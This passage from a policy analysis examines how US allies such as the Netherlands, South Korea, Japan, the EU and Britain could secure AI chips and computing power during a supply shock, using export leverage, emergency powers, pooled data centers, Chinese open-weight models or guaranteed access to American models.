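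### Withholding machines, memory and materials

A few allies could threaten American chip production directly. Dutch exporters already need licenses to ship some advanced chipmaking machines outside the EU, and the Dutch government could delay or refuse those licenses. Japan and South Korea have export control laws too. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy, but the procedure takes months, and the EU would have to establish that a shortage rule was coercion.

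The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each threat would affect American production. They are conjecture, since no ally has cut off the United States in this way.

| What an ally could withhold | When US production would suffer | What would limit the threat |
|---|---|---|
| New Dutch lithography machines | After a year or more | Existing machines would keep working |
| Dutch spare parts and servicing | Within weeks or months | ASML needs American components |
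| South Korean high-bandwidth memory | Within weeks, once stocks ran out | South Korean plants need American equipment and service |
| Japanese chemicals and packaging materials | Within months | Buyers could use stocks and look for other suppliers |

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. But a new machine takes months to install and longer to add much output, so refusing to ship one to the United States would hardly affect a year-long shortage. Withholding parts and engineers for machines already there would have an effect sooner.

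ASML depends on the United States because its Californian subsidiary makes the light sources for these machines. If Washington stopped exports of those parts, which it could do, ASML could not build new machines for anyone. The two governments already disagree over how far the Netherlands should restrict sales to China. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, reports continuing tension over a US bill, the MATCH Act.

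Withholding memory would be a stronger threat. Micron makes most of its ordinary memory chips in Taiwan and Japan, and builds high-bandwidth memory from the same kind of chip. If Taiwan's plants closed, American companies would need memory from South Korean and Japanese factories to finish even the few processors they could still make.

But South Korea would need those processors too. If it withheld its memory, both countries could end up with parts and no finished AI chips. The most promising outcome for South Korea would be a deal to supply memory for all the surviving processors in return for a fixed share of the finished chips. SK Hynix and Samsung would probably resist a longer embargo because they would lose their largest customers. *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the industry opposes government involvement even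 without an embargo.

The United States could also retaliate by withdrawing maintenance support for chipmaking equipment. When it tightened chip controls on China in October 2022, American equipment companies pulled engineers out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days. If South Korean plants lost the same support, they would keep running at first, but their machines would gradually become harder to maintain.

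Japan tried to use chip materials against South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor. It began requiring individual licenses to export three materials there, including photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits. South Korean companies found other suppliers and kept their factories running. When Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023, its exports of one of the materials, hydrogen fluoride, were still far below their earlier level, and it had permanently lost some customers.

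That case suggests that withholding inputs works best as a brief threat, before buyers have time to find alternatives. It does not prove that a complete ban would fail, because Japan continued to approve some exports and replacing several materials at once would be harder. Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and would be least likely to risk a confrontation with Washington if China were blockading Taiwan.

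### Emergency powers over plants and stocks

Governments could also keep more of what their own factories produce. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, member governments can activate a crisis stage if a serious chip shortage threatens critical sectors. The Commission can then request information from companies, require certain plants to fill particular orders first, and buy chips for member states that ask it to.

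These powers resemble the US Defense Production Act but cover fewer factories. The Commission can give priority orders only to plants that have a special status under the Chips Act, or whose owners accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public support. Europe also makes hardly any advanced AI chips. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for example, is building a plant to make older types of chips for cars and factories. In the crisis stage, priority orders could keep a hospital supplied with the ordinary chips in its equipment, but not with H100s for its data center.

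The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 in June 2026 as part of a larger package on technological sovereignty, which CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* describes. EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to negotiate. The final version cannot give the EU advanced chip factories quickly, whatever powers it contains.

The EU also has a general power to require permission for exports of essential goods in short supply, which it used for protective equipment in 2020 and COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. In March 2021 Italy, with the Commission's support, blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. So EU governments have been willing to withhold scarce goods from an ally, at least when they believed a company was failing to meet its commitments to them.

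South Korea and Japan have used emergency laws too. In March 2020 South Korea required mask makers to sell 80% of their output through public channels and banned most exports. Japan used a law from the 1973 oil crisis to order manufacturers to sell masks to the government, which then sent them to Hokkaido. Officials could try to use similar powers for memory or servers, but memory stacks, unlike masks, are useless until someone combines them with processors.

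Taiwan's powers over chip exports would matter mainly for finished chips still in its warehouses, assuming they could leave the island. In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa over a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. In a wider crisis, it could try to choose which allies got its remaining stock. It would have reason to put the United States first, because its defense could depend on American help.

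### Taking control of American-owned data centers

Allied governments could get computing power sooner from the American-owned data centers already in their countries. Many could try to requisition the buildings or equipment under emergency laws. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, lets ministers make temporary rules for requisitioning property in an emergency. Ministers would have to show that the chip shortage threatened serious harm, and a company could challenge them in court.

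A less drastic order would leave Microsoft or Amazon in charge but require it to serve hospitals, power companies and other essential users first. Governments could also negotiate these terms in advance, when a cloud company wants land or a connection to the electricity grid. This would be much easier than seizing chips during a crisis.

A government that seized a data center would have the hardware but might not be able to run it. Cloud companies control the software and accounts, often from other countries, and encrypt customers' data. They could lock out the new operators or stop sending updates and spare parts. The government would also need engineers who could rebuild the service without the company's help.

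The Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 gives some idea of the disruption that retaliation could cause. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but Chinese-owned. On September 30 a Dutch minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to gain power over the company's decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries faced shortages. The minister suspended the order in November.

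An ally that took over an American data center could run into the same problem as the Dutch government did with Nexperia, even though Nexperia makes simple chips and the Dutch order was meant to stop it from moving technology and production abroad. The ally would control only one part of a business that depended on other parts elsewhere. The takeover would also make other cloud companies less willing to build in that country. A government might accept those consequences if its hospitals were about to lose essential services, but probably not to help a local company train a larger model.

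### Pooling purchases and computing power

Smaller allies could pool their purchases to avoid bidding against one another. The EU did this with COVID-19 vaccines, when the Commission negotiated contracts and member states could take shares based on population. The EU's Chips Act would also allow joint purchases. But joint buying would not increase the supply of chips, and a seller with plenty of American customers would have little reason to offer the EU a discount.

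Shared data centers could use scarce hardware more efficiently. The EU plans four or five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Five of them, equipped with GB300s, would provide about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That would be a large addition for Europe, but their 500,000 chips would be slightly fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report for a single American site, Colossus 2.

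The EU would have to import those processors, so gigafactories that were still empty when supply stopped would not help. Finished ones would be much more useful, because governments could reserve computing time on them for essential services and move work between countries so that chips didn't sit idle in one place while users queued in another. Governments would have to agree on those rules beforehand, because the host country could face strong pressure to serve its own users first.

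Britain is trying to build up its public computing power, and in about a year expanded it from 2 to 21 exaflops, or quintillions of operations a second. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI could run useful models for essential services, but it could not replace the computing power British customers rent from American companies.

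Smaller countries could share a data center, which would cost each of them much less than building its own. The UAE, for example, has already financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Belfield argued that access to chips could persuade allies to join the largest kind of joint project and accept common security rules. A shortage would strengthen that incentive, but the United States could also set harsher terms because it would control most of the chips.

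The partners would still depend on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A jointly owned data center would at least let its members decide who used the chips they already had.

### Turning to Chinese chips and open models

Allies could also turn to China for chips, although that would be politically very hard if China had caused the crisis by blockading Taiwan. It would be easier if an earthquake had caused it, especially for countries that already buy Chinese telecom equipment.

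Even then, China would have few chips to sell, since its own companies are short of them. If it exported a quarter of the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected its factories to make in 2026, foreign buyers would get about 97,500 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the computing power of one EU gigafactory filled with GB300s.

Chinese chips have improved enough for serious AI work. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion article, mentions a Chinese model from June 2026 that may match Mythos on cybersecurity. Its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. This suggests that the chips can be good enough, but it doesn't show that China has any to spare. Buyers would also have to adapt their software and risk breaking US rules on certain Chinese chips.

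Chinese open-weight models are a more practical substitute because anyone can download them and run them on chips they already own. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

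That test covered only hacking, and open models have improved since. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A three-month delay might matter very little for translation, office work or medical records.

But an open model still needs hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, a number that would fit in one GB300 rack. A ministry could run one copy, but serving a whole country would take many more. Governments would have to download the weights before a crisis, because Beijing could stop new releases and Washington could pressure companies that host Chinese models. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on such models in July 2026. A government could keep using weights it had already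 stored, but would still have to check them for security problems.

The June cutoff gave foreign companies another reason to consider these models. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, an opinion piece, claims that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic sources" of AI. The claim is plausible, but the piece does not measure how many customers switched. Many companies could keep an open model as a backup and still use American models most of the time.

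### Accepting fewer chips in return for access to models

An ally could instead accept a smaller share of new chips if the United States guaranteed access to American models. This would suit many users, such as a tax office that needs software to read forms, and the ally would save the cost of building data centers.

In the June cutoff, customers lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users had no contractual remedy. A company cannot promise to keep serving foreign customers if its own government orders it to stop, so an ally would need a commitment from Washington as well as from the company.

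Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and enforceable guarantees. They also suggest fallback purchase rights. For a chip shortage, an agreement would also need to specify quantities, such as the reserved chip-hours in the worked case, because a right to use a model does not help much if American customers have taken all the available computing time.

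Allies might still doubt the promise. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. The EU spent billions on its own system, Galileo, although most of its members were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI. But a European copy of the American AI industry would cost far more to maintain than Galileo, because satellites can run for years, while developers of leading AI models have to keep buying new chips and training new models.

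As a compromise, an ally could keep a licensed American model in a data center that the ally controls. It could then run the model for a while even if Washington cut off updates. The US government would have to permit this, and the developer would have to trust the ally to protect the model from theft. The ally would also need enough chips of its own, so it could not bargain away too much of its hardware.

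This would be easier for Britain or Japan than for a small country without advanced data centers. Small countries have the most to gain from rented models but are least able to make Washington keep a promise. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a basic national capacity to run open or licensed models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A small country could buy that capacity before a crisis and use it for hospitals and other essential services, while renting American models for everything else.
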